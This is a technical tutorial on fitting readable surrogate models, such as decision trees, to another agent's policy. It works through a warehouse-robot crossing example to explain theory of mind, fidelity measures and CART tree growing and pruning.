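# Learning simple, readable models of another agent's policy

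## What it means to model another agent by imitating it

Agent modelling means building models that predict what another agent will do. The other agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the modeller may be a second agent that has to act alongside it or an engineer who wants to understand it. The practice goes back at least to 1951, when Brown introduced "fictitious play", in which each player in a game predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of the other's past moves. Researchers have since built such models for chess, poker, negotiation and robot soccer. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its current goal.

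Some of these models work by imitation. The modeller records what the agent does in each situation and fits a small model, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) or a short program, to choose the same actions. This model is called a surrogate, and the agent it imitates is called the target agent. A surrogate is useful if people can read it and its predictions are good enough to act on. However, a surrogate can match nearly every recorded step and still be wrong about the agent's next decision.

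### States, actions and other agents

At each moment the environment is in some state, which for a warehouse robot includes positions, loads and battery charge. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

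When several agents share the environment, the next state depends on all their actions together. Game theorists call this a stochastic game. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, write the aim of agent *i* over *T* steps as

$$\pi^{i*} = \arg\max_{\pi^i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t \;\middle|\; s_1, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

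Here $r^i_t$ is the agent's reward at step *t*, $s_1$ is the starting state, and $\pi^{-i}$ is the policies of all the other agents. Because $\pi^{-i}$ is to the right of the bar, the agent is looking for a best response, the policy that gets the most reward against these particular agents. The best response may change if their policies change. This is why agents so often learn a model of $\pi^{-i}$, although the mathematics doesn't require one, since an agent can also learn by trial and error what earns reward.

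Take two warehouse robots, A and B, whose aisles cross. When they approach the crossing together, B either goes or yields. If B is going to yield, A does best to drive on; if B is going to go, A should brake. So A needs a prediction of B, and it has a log of 100 encounters:

| Distance of A | B's load | Encounters | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Loaded | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Far | Unloaded | 30 | 30 | 0 |
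| Near | Loaded | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Near | Unloaded | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The log also includes B's battery level, which was low in ten encounters. These were seven of the encounters where A was far, and all three where B went even though A was near and B had no load.

### Theory of mind, and what machine learning made of it

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought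 she had grasped the actor's purpose, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she was just completing sequences she knew from her own life.

The usual test of whether children understand false beliefs is the Sally-Anne task. Sally hides an object and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child says where Sally will look when she returns. Three-year-olds tend to name the object's new location, while children from about four and a half or five name the place where Sally left it. Researchers dispute what the task measures. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) tested 230 children and found that three-year-olds did as well as five- and six-year-olds when the experimenter didn't tell them where the object had gone. This suggests that the younger children had some grasp of false belief, but their own knowledge of the object's location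 interfered.

Psychologists also disagree about what "theory of mind" means. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), written by a panel of specialists, identifies two meanings. Some researchers use the term for the general ability to attribute mental states. Others use it only for attributing them through folk-psychological knowledge of how beliefs and behaviour are related. The panel recommended calling the general ability "mentalizing".

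In machine learning, the term "theory of mind" is used more loosely still. Riemer and colleagues observe that in multi-agent reinforcement learning (the study of several agents that learn from reward in a shared environment) it generally means predicting another agent's actions, and that few people in the field care whether the predictor contains anything like a description of a mind. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, go further, arguing that claims about theory of mind in AI systems are really claims about behavioural prediction. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues for a return to the stricter sense, in which a machine with a theory of mind should explain why an agent acts as it does. A program that extrapolates a pedestrian's path cannot do this. A working definition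 that keeps Cuzzolin's requirement is the ability to predict and explain another agent's behaviour using a model of what drives it, such as the agent's beliefs and goals.

### What the agent does, and why

By that definition, a surrogate of the policy is only part of a theory of mind. The rule "B yields when A is near and B is unloaded" describes what B does. A model of B's goals might instead include B's priority for loaded trips and its need to reach its charger before the battery runs out. We could then derive when B goes and when it yields from those goals.

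Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an agent is reasoning about another agent's mind. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) give the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. The colleague cannot tell whether that person reasoned about what the colleague wanted or always opens doors. The same paper cites a program for the negotiation game Coloured Trails that learned purely statistically from records of human play and did about as well as a program that reasons explicitly about the other player's mind.

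Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, turned this into an objection to most experiments on apes. Suppose a subordinate chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant one has seen. It may be reasoning that the dominant knows where the food is, or it may equally have learned that dominants go after food they were facing when it was put down. Every inference about a mental state starts from some such regularity in behaviour, so the regularity alone would predict the behaviour just as well. They proposed a test in a situation where the chimpanzee has learned no regularity. It first tries on two buckets, one opaque and one that can be seen through, distinguished only by colour. Then, for the first time, it begs for food from people who are wearing them. If it picks the person who can see, a learned habit can't explain the choice.

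The same logic applies to robots. On the states in the log, a good surrogate and a good model of B's goals agree, and the surrogate takes less computation. In new states, their predictions can differ. If the warehouse moves the charger to the far side of the crossing, the goal model can be used to predict how B will respond, while the surrogate keeps applying its old rule. Premack and Woodruff similarly held that associations are enough in highly familiar situations and that theories are for novel ones. But the goal model's advantage depends on how well it guesses B's goals, and B's log is consistent with several possible goals.

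### Fitting a readable model

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, state the imitation problem in a general form. Leaving out one complication for the moment, it reads

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi'(s_t),\, a_t\big)$$

The record has *N* pairs of a state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the target took there. The class $\Pi$ contains the models the modeller will consider, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting one action when the target took another. The best surrogate is the model in $\Pi$ with the smallest total penalty. For a robot that either goes or yields, the natural penalty is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Bewley and colleagues modelled simulated vehicles with five levels of acceleration and used the difference between the predicted and actual levels as the penalty, so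 small errors were penalised less than large ones.

Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to imitate a target agent from a log of its behaviour. Each line of the log is a labelled example, with the state as the input and the action as the label. The modeller does not need to know the target's rewards.

At the crossing, the best rule depends on how large a class of rules the modeller allows. The rule "always go" has 27 mismatches in 100 encounters. The best one-feature rule, "yield when A is near", has 23, and the best two-feature rule, "yield when A is near and B is unloaded", has 3. Adding "and the battery is not low" removes those 3. A modeller who allows at most two features gets a surrogate that is right in 97 encounters, and all three errors fall in the one situation where A would drive on, expecting B to yield, and B would drive on too.

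But the modeller may not know which features the target responds to. Bewley and colleagues therefore had to learn which of 308 candidate features to use, along with the rule itself. In the crossing log, the battery looks like the right feature. If B had gone in three of those 30 encounters at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a low battery is 1 in 4,060. That match is weaker evidence if somebody tried hundreds of features before finding it. And a feature can fit perfectly without being the cause, as Riemer and colleagues point out. If B shows an amber light whenever its battery is low, a rule about the light fits the log just as well, but it will stop predicting B's behaviour if the bulb fails.

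Restricting the class of models makes them easier to read, reduces the data they need and lets them run faster, although a large neural network could fit almost anything. Bewley and colleagues want people to be able to understand and predict how the model works, which for them means using trees and features built from simple operations such as "distance to the next junction". Albrecht and Stone calculate that a table of the target's behaviour, conditioned on *n* observations with *m* possible values each, can need $m^n$ entries. With 100 encounters, a modeller can cover the 8 situations that three yes-or-no features produce, but not the 1,024 that ten produce. A compact rule applies what was learned in one situation to others. A two-feature rule also takes at most two comparisons to run, which is useful for a robot that has little time at a crossing. However, compact models can be hard to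 fit. Albrecht and Stone note that learning one such model, the finite automaton, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

A simple class of models cannot express every behaviour. Bewley and colleagues tried their method on two hand-written driving policies. One was a decision tree, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other included a controller that adjusts speed continuously, and there the trees' accuracy stopped at around 97.5%, with 125,000 training examples. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. A model that outputs a single action per state also cannot reproduce randomness. If B did toss a weighted coin when near and unloaded, such a model could at best output the more likely action. Nor can a fixed rule follow a target that is still learning, which is a concern when B may be keeping a log of A.

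### Watching, asking and probing

How much of this a modeller can check depends on their access to the target agent. Bewley and colleagues assume the least access, where the modeller only observes each state and the action that follows. In practice, a modeller may not see even the actions directly. Albrecht and Stone note that in robot soccer, a player has to infer from the ball's movement that a pass took place.

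A passive observer learns only about the states that happen to come up. The log has no encounter in which A is near and B is loaded and low on battery, so any prediction for that case is an extrapolation. The general problem, in which a surrogate is used in states that differ from those it was fitted on, is called distribution shift. In the traffic experiments, trees fitted only on the smallest track did poorly on the others, probably because that track had too few arrangements of vehicles.

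With query access, the modeller can ask what the target would do in any state. This is realistic when the target is software and somebody has a copy to run. The modeller can then fill gaps in the log with one query per missing state. Nobody has query access to a stranger's robot or a human driver.

Probing lies between these. A probe is an action, or a whole way of playing, that a modeller chooses in order to bring the target into a state that tests the current model. Robot A could time its approach to arrive near the crossing just when B is low on charge. But a modeller controls only part of the situation. A can choose to be nearby, but it has to wait for B's battery to run down, and if the test goes badly the robots collide. Albrecht and Stone list safe and efficient exploration of models as an open problem in the field.

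### Predicting in play, and explaining to people

The first use of a surrogate is to inform decisions during play. A planner can run it forward to predict how the target would react to each course of action, and choose accordingly. Predictions improve play only if the agent acts on them. Riemer and colleagues had open-source language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. LLAMA-2 70B predicted that move 96.8% of the time, yet it scored 0.97 points a round below the best possible play, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Random play would have done about as well. Always playing the move that beats the model's own prediction would have fallen short by only 0.05 points a round.

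Those models are old, but the gap remains. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with limited knowledge have to coordinate, Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on questions about what the other agents believed and 6.7% on the tasks themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats "literal" theory of mind (predicting others) and "functional" theory of mind (adapting to them) as separate abilities. A surrogate that feeds a planner avoids the problem, at least in games simple enough to plan in, because the planner always uses the surrogate's predictions to choose its actions.

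The other use is explanation. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) point out that people understand one another through high-level models that are good enough for prediction and planning, without knowing anything about each other's neurons. They hoped that learned models of behaviour could provide the same kind of understanding between people and machines. Their own model of other agents was a neural network, but a readable surrogate serves this purpose directly. An engineer can follow a decision tree from the state to the action and see what would have had to be different for the robot to yield.

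Robot A could use a model that no human can read, as long as it predicts the next move quickly and correctly. The engineer, however, needs a model short enough to hold in mind, and the obvious way to shorten the rule at the crossing is to leave the battery out of it.

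## How to measure whether a surrogate is faithful

Leaving the battery out of the rule for robot B causes three wrong predictions in 100 encounters. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the rule is for. An engineer who wants to replace B's controller with a readable one cares how well the robot drives using the rule, while someone who wants to predict what B will do cares how closely the rule matches B, including B's mistakes. Researchers call this closeness fidelity, and a fidelity score means little unless they say which states they measured it on.

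### A good player or a good account

In the 1990s, researchers were already turning neural networks into readable rules. Andrews and colleagues (1995) proposed judging such rules by their fidelity to the network, their accuracy on the task, their consistency (whether similar training data produce similar rules) and how easily people can understand them. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected that fidelity and accuracy conflict. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the output of the rules, $h(x)$ for the right answer and $\ell$ for the penalty for a mismatch. Then

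$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(\hat f(x), h(x)\big)$$

Where the network is wrong, the rules can't be both accurate and faithful to the network. Zhou advised deciding first what the rules are for. Accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network, and fidelity matters if people will keep using the network and want to understand it.

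For classifiers, the conflict between fidelity and accuracy is usually small. With a penalty of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the two scores can differ only on inputs where the network is wrong. If the network is wrong on 2% of inputs, the scores are within two percentage points of each other.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, argues that the conflict is worse for agents. An agent's task does not define a correct action for each state, only a return, which is the total reward over an episode. Very different policies can earn the same return, and one different action can ruin an episode, so the target's error rate no longer limits the gap.

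Suppose that B's three dashes at the crossing on a low battery are a fault, and that a well-designed robot would have yielded. The rule that ignores the battery then drives better than B because it leaves out the fault, which also makes it a less accurate description of B. An engineer who read the rule would not learn about the fault. Bewley compares this kind of surrogate to a scientific instrument, and says it should be judged by how well it reveals the target's flaws, not by how well it performs the task.

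### Agreement, and on whose states

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate $\hat\pi$ and the target $\pi$ choose the same action. If $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the target visits, this is

$$F_{\text{target}} = \Pr_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

A log of the target's behaviour is enough to estimate it. However, common situations dominate the average, and the log may not contain the states that a surrogate would get into through its own mistakes. To cover those, the modeller can let the surrogate act and use the states it reaches:

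$$F_{\text{surrogate}} = \Pr_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

Measuring agreement on the states a surrogate visits requires query access to the target, because the target may never have visited some of them. The surrogate could also score well by visiting only states where the right action is easy to guess. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from records of their play. To avoid this problem, they always let the hidden program play the test games.

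Robot A has a different problem. The real B will be at the crossing, so it doesn't matter where the surrogate would drive. But A will drive differently once it has a model of B, and which encounters occur depends on both robots. A therefore needs to know how often the surrogate is right in the encounters that arise when A acts on it. Suppose A starts to seek out encounters where it expects B to yield, which under the two-feature rule are those where A is near and B is unloaded. The log gives these scores:

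| Surrogate | Agreement in the whole log | Agreement when A is near and B unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 73% | 10% |
| Yield if A is near | 77% | 90% |
| Yield if A is near and B is unloaded | 97% | 90% |
| The same, unless B's battery is low | 100% | 100% |

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without the majority-action baseline, which is the score of a rule that always predicts the target's most common action. Here that rule is "always go", which scores 73% without using any information about the state. "Yield if A is near" scores 77%, only four points higher. In the encounters that A now seeks out, the most common action is to yield, so the baseline is 90%. The 97% rule also scores 90% there, because it predicts "yield" every time. It helped A choose these encounters, but it predicts the target's actions within them no better than the baseline does.

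These figures are also uncertain. With 27 matches in 30 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%. The battery rule's advantage comes from three encounters in the same log A used to fit the rule. If A drew a random sample of 100 encounters from the log, with replacement, about one such sample in 20 would contain none of the three, and A would have no reason to include the battery in the rule. A modeller should at least score the rule on encounters that weren't used to fit it.

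### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

A modeller can also measure agreement only on states that matter, or give those states more weight:

$$F_{w} = \frac{\sum_t w(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s_t) = \pi(s_t)\big]}{\sum_t w(s_t)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $w(s_t)$ is the weight of the state at step *t*. Bewley suggests selecting states that critically influence the return or are relevant to a particular question about the target.

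At the crossing, A collides with B if it wrongly expects B to yield, but only stops needlessly if it wrongly expects B to go. Suppose a collision is as bad as 100 needless stops, and weight each encounter by how bad a wrong prediction there would be. "Always go" then scores 99.6%, and the rule that was right 97% of the time scores 95.9%. Over 100 encounters, A makes 27 needless stops if it relies on "always go" and has three collisions if it relies on the other rule. Although "always go" describes B poorly, it is the better model for A to act on whenever a collision is worse than nine needless stops.

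The weakness of this measure is that the modeller has to choose the weights. Choosing them well requires knowing how serious different mistakes are, and a careless or motivated modeller can find weights that make almost any surrogate look good.

### Comparing returns and visited states

Instead of comparing actions one at a time, a modeller can let the surrogate act in the target's place and compare the results. If $J(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy, the difference in return is

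$$\big|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)\big|$$

Comparing the surrogate's return with the original agent's picks up errors that a high rate of agreement on actions can hide, such as a single wrong action that ends an episode. But equal returns are weak evidence of fidelity, because a robot that takes the left aisle may deliver as many loads as one that takes the right.

A stricter comparison looks at everything the two policies do. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of steps in which a policy is in state *s* and takes action *a*. One measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

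$$\mathrm{JS}(\rho_{\hat\pi}, \rho_\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\hat\pi} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_{\hat\pi} + \rho_\pi)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the rule without the battery took over B's wheels, and the mix of encounters stayed the same, the divergence would be 0.03, which is just the 3% disagreement again. It would grow if the rule's choices led the robot into different encounters.

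The modeller can estimate this distance without query access, because each policy only has to act on its own. With many features, the estimate needs a lot of data, and a single number doesn't show where the two policies differ. Bewley notes that only one policy can produce a given distribution of states and actions, so a surrogate with a perfect match would also have perfect fidelity and the same return. Strictly, this holds only for states that the target visits, so even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the surrogate is faithful elsewhere.

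### Targets that act at random, and actions that are nearly right

When the target's choices are random, agreement can rank a crude model above a perfect one. Suppose that when A is near and B is unloaded, B chooses at random, going 10% of the time and yielding otherwise. A perfect copy of B, choosing independently, would match B's action in only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of those encounters. A rule that always predicts "yield" would match in 90%.

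The usual remedy is to let the surrogate output a probability for each action and to score it by the average log-likelihood of what the target did:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Scores closer to zero are better. A surrogate that is certain and correct in the other 70 encounters and gives "go" a 10% chance in these 30 scores −0.098 (with natural logarithms). Lowering that chance to 1% gives −0.141, and lowering it to zero gives minus infinity, because B went three times. This severity is useful, but it also means one surprise can outweigh thousands of good predictions. A modeller also can't compare log-likelihoods between targets, because even a perfect model scores worse on a more random target. Like $F_{\text{target}}$, the score depends on which states are in the log.

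Some actions are also closer to each other than others. In poker, raising by 90 chips is nearly the same as raising by 100, while folding is a different decision altogether. Rahmani and colleagues therefore use a graded distance $d$ between actions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and average it over the *T* steps of a game:

$$D(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(\hat\pi(s_t), \pi(s_t)\big)$$

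If $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, *D* is the disagreement rate. For poker, $d$ is 1 when only one of the players folds. Otherwise it is the difference between the logarithms of the two bets, scaled by the player's stack. With a stack of 1,000 chips, raises of 90 and 100 are 0.015 apart, while raises of 10 and 50 are 0.22 apart. For RobotRumble, a game between teams of robots, attacking in the wrong direction counts as half an error and moving instead of attacking counts as a whole one. In BattleSnake, where a snake moves up, down, left or right, any mismatch counts as a whole error, because a neighbouring direction may be fatal.

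Every such scale depends on a judgement about what matters. For RoboCode, a tank game, $d$ averages the differences in five controls, including speed and firepower, so a surrogate that never fired but otherwise matched the target would be at most 0.2 away from it, even if it fought badly.

Raw distances are also hard to compare across games. When Rahmani and colleagues took other players' programs at random instead of reconstructing the target, the distance was 0.57 in Halite, a game of territory, but only 0.10 in RoboCode. To adjust for this, they report the share of an initial distance that a reconstruction removes:

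$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

$D_0$ is the distance between a simple starter program and the target, and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest distance that the model's reconstructions reached in any round. With "always go" as the starter, $D_0$ at the crossing is 0.27. The rule "yield if A is near" removes 15% of that distance, and the version that also considers B's load removes 89%. These percentages separate the two rules far more clearly than 77% and 97% do.

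A weak starter program makes any reconstruction look good. $D_{\min}$ also uses the best round, chosen in hindsight, but in 16–55% of cases, depending on the model, the final reconstruction was worse than an earlier one. The twelve models' average scores of 34–72% are therefore somewhat better than a user would get by keeping the last version.

### How far fidelity and performance come apart

Bewley holds that improving a surrogate's fidelity gives no assurance about its return. At the top of the scale this is too strong. Take a target and a surrogate that never act at random. If they agree in every state the target visits, they start in the same place, take the same action, arrive at the same next state, and so on to the end, so their returns are equal. If they disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of the target's states, they still behave identically until the first disagreement. In an episode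 of *T* steps, the chance of any disagreement is at most $\varepsilon T$, and so

$$\big|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon T\,(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$$

where $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With 99% agreement over ten steps, the returns differ by at most a tenth of the possible range. With 99.9% agreement over 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon T$ is 1 and any difference is possible. So Bewley's claim holds for long tasks, but a nearly perfect surrogate of a short task has to perform about as well as its target.

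The traffic experiments of Bewley, Lawry and Richards fit this. Their largest trees matched the target in over 99.9% of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also cites a tree that Coppens and colleagues (2019) fitted to an agent playing Mario. The tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's and didn't improve when the tree grew from six levels to seven. This is weaker evidence, because the tree's reward would also level off if its fidelity had stopped improving.

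Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that how often a surrogate matches its agent can be a poor guide to how well it plays. They trained agents on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, using three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), and compressed each screen into 16 features. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the agent's choices and used these estimates to find states on the border between one action and another. They found one state for each pair of actions, 36 in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner, recorded the agent's action in each, and fitted decision trees and regressions to the results. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each action, matched the PPO agent 82.9% of the time but played poorly. In Road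 Runner, a tree matched the DQN agent only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the agent.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. The surrogates learned from very few states, all of them borderline. Qian and Zhao averaged fidelity over 100 episodes without saying whether the agent or the surrogate was playing. They also gave no majority-action baseline, so we can't tell how 82.9% compares with always guessing the agent's most common action. The follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), shows why that baseline matters. Its A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one in Road Runner did the same in all 278,159. Any surrogate trained on such an agent's actions would match it perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly set those cases aside.

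*ReShap* also fits its surrogates to every state that the agent visits, and a surrogate with higher fidelity can still perform worse. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, a tree matched the DQN agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a better lander, but the tree is the better account of this agent. It has higher fidelity, and its return is closer to the agent's, differing by 54 percentage points compared with 98 for the regression.

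*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) compares five surrogates of agents that command soldiers in the video game StarCraft II. With three soldiers, the three surrogates with the highest fidelity also won the most games. With eight soldiers, all five surrogates matched the agent in 76.5% to 79.1% of states, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%, and the surrogate with the highest fidelity won 24.0% of its games.

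A similar result holds for models that were not meant to be readable. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained neural networks to copy strong players of a card game. Quadrupling the training data raised the win rate by 8 points, but the other differences in how well the networks fitted held-out games did not lead to more wins.

If a surrogate's return is much higher or lower than its target's, the two must behave differently somewhere, whatever their agreement rate. Equal returns don't show that they behave the same way, so the modeller still has to compare their actions.

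### What papers report as fidelity

Recent papers use the word for different quantities:

| Work | Measure | States | Reported with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | Share of matching actions | Not specified | Game score |
| Qian and colleagues | Share of matching actions | Not specified | Share of the agent's return |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of matching actions, under the name "consistency" | The target's | Reward, win rate and a combined score |
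| Rahmani and colleagues | Graded distance between actions | The target's, in held-out games | Share of the initial distance removed |

Liu and colleagues' combined score is the average of normalised reward and agreement. A surrogate that scores 0.9 for reward and 0.5 for agreement gets the same 0.7 as one that scores 0.5 for reward and 0.9 for agreement, although an engineer who wants to understand the agent should choose the second. Bewley warns against this kind of compromise.

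Bewley also criticises work that measures fidelity on one set of states and draws conclusions about another. Bastani and colleagues (2018) trained a tree to match an agent in the states the tree itself reached, then analysed the tree to prove that the agent was stable and robust. If the agent visits different states, a proof about the tree may not hold for the agent.

### Size as a stand-in for readability

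A larger surrogate can usually match its target more closely, so papers often also report size as a rough measure of readability. Size may be the number of leaves in a tree (the end points, which each give an action), the number of features in a regression, or the number of lines in a program. The four rules for the crossing need trees with one, two, three and four leaves. The hidden programs in *RevengeBench* have between 29 and 443 non-empty lines and are written in four programming languages, and a line of C may do more or less than a line of Python.

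Size is easy to count, but a modeller can reduce it without making the tree any clearer. For example, a modeller could define a new feature, "B is free to wait", that is true exactly when A is near, B is unloaded and its battery is not low. The four-leaf tree would then shrink to two leaves with the same fidelity, but the complexity would have moved into the feature's definition. Size also doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. One of Qian and Zhao's trees for Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 12, a number that a neural network computed from the screen, is at most 14,173.283. A LunarLander tree in *ReShap* first tests the craft's vertical speed, which a reader can picture.

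The published scores may belong to a different model from the one people read. *ReShap* prints its trees to only three levels to keep them legible, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. Anyone who intends to rely on the short tree should score it separately. Those scores still won't show whether people can predict the agent from the tree (its simulatability), which can only be measured by testing people.

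A short tree makes it practical to report fidelity for each leaf. The trees in *ReShap* show how many training states ended up at each leaf and what share of them had the same action. The three-leaf tree at the crossing has an overall fidelity of 97%, but its predictions are correct for every state at two leaves and for 27 out of 30 at the leaf that predicts B will yield.

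## Learning a decision tree from observed actions

With three yes-or-no features, a modeller can find the best tree for the crossing by hand. Most settings are harder. In a simulation with eleven cars, the raw state is a list of positions and speeds, while a driver probably responds to something computed from them, such as the gap to the next car. Bewley and colleagues therefore look for two things, a function $\phi'$ that turns the raw state into features and a tree $\pi'$ that turns the features into an action:

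$$\min_{\phi' \in \Phi,\; \pi' \in \Pi} \; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi'(\phi'(s_t)),\, a_t\big)$$

Learning both at once is difficult in general, so they generate every feature they would be willing to read, grow a large tree that may use any of them, and then prune it. The features left in the pruned tree make up $\phi'$.

### Generating candidate features

Bewley and colleagues start from eight basic operations. Some look up a position or a speed, or find the next junction ahead or the next vehicle ahead or behind. One switches between the two points on the track that make up a junction. Another measures the separation between two positions, and the last subtracts one speed or separation from another.

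Chaining these operations produces features. To get a car's distance to the next junction, a chain finds the junction, looks up both positions and measures the distance between them. To compare the car's speed with that of a rival approaching the same junction, another chain finds the junction, switches to its other side, finds the next vehicle behind that point, looks up both speeds and subtracts. Limiting the chains to a depth of six gives 308 features, and an engineer can work out what each one means by following its chain.

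The modeller has to know what sort of thing matters in traffic, but doesn't have to guess the exact features. However, the method can only find features that some chain of these eight operations can produce, which rules out battery level, for example.

### Growing the tree

Bewley and colleagues next compute all the features for every recorded state and store them with the action that the target took there. They then grow a tree with a slightly modified version of CART, a standard algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the examples in one node and searches for the yes-or-no test that best separates examples with different actions. For a numerical feature, such as distance, this includes finding the best threshold. CART then splits the examples by the chosen test and repeats the search in each group.

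To compare tests, CART needs a measure of how mixed the actions in a node are. If $P_n(a)$ is the share of examples in node *n* with action *a*, the impurity of the node is

$$I(n) = \sum_{a}\sum_{a'} P_n(a)\,P_n(a')\,\ell(a,a')$$

This is the average penalty for drawing two examples from the node at random and using the action in one to predict the action in the other. If $\ell$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, only the pairs with different actions count, and the formula becomes

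$$I(n) = \sum_a P_n(a)\big(1 - P_n(a)\big) = 1 - \sum_a P_n(a)^2$$

which is the Gini impurity, the usual measure for classification trees. The general version is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose half the examples in a node have acceleration level 1 and the other half have level 2. The Gini impurity is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the second half had level 5. With the difference in levels as the penalty, the impurity is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so CART works harder to separate braking hard from speeding up than to separate two similar accelerations.

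At the crossing, B goes in 73 encounters and yields in 27, so the impurity at the root is 1 − 0.73² − 0.27² = 0.394. A split leaves the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of encounters in each:

| First split | Side where B always goes | Mixed side | Impurity of mixed side | Impurity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 50 far | 50 near: 23 go, 27 yield | 0.497 | 0.248 |
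| Load | 40 loaded | 60 unloaded: 33 go, 27 yield | 0.495 | 0.297 |
| Battery | 10 low | 90 not low: 63 go, 27 yield | 0.420 | 0.378 |

Each candidate split separates out a group in which B always goes, and CART chooses distance because its group is the largest. Among the 50 near encounters, splitting on load reduces the impurity of the whole tree to 0.054, while splitting on battery would reduce it only to 0.230. After the split on load, the only mixed node has A near and B unloaded, with 27 yields and 3 goes. Splitting that node on battery reduces the impurity to 0.

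Impurity is useful for choosing splits because a split can reduce it without reducing the number of wrong predictions. After a first split on load or on battery, for example, the best prediction is still "go" on both sides, with 27 errors, the same as with no split. But CART evaluates only one split at a time, so if B's choice depended on a combination of two features, and neither feature was informative by itself, CART might pick neither.

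With only two actions, the penalties have no effect on which split is chosen. The impurity is then $P(\text{go})\,P(\text{yield})$ times the sum of the two penalties, so raising the collision penalty a hundredfold multiplies every number in the table by the same factor. The penalties matter later, when the modeller decides what each leaf should predict and which splits to keep.

### Pruning it back

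Bewley and colleagues let the tree grow until every leaf is pure, which makes it much too large, and some of its splits will reflect chance. Suppose the battery level were missing from the log and a modeller gave CART 308 numerical features unrelated to B's behaviour. Each feature has a 1 in 2,030 chance of giving B's three dashes the three highest or three lowest values among the 30 near, unloaded encounters, so that a single threshold would separate them perfectly. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%.

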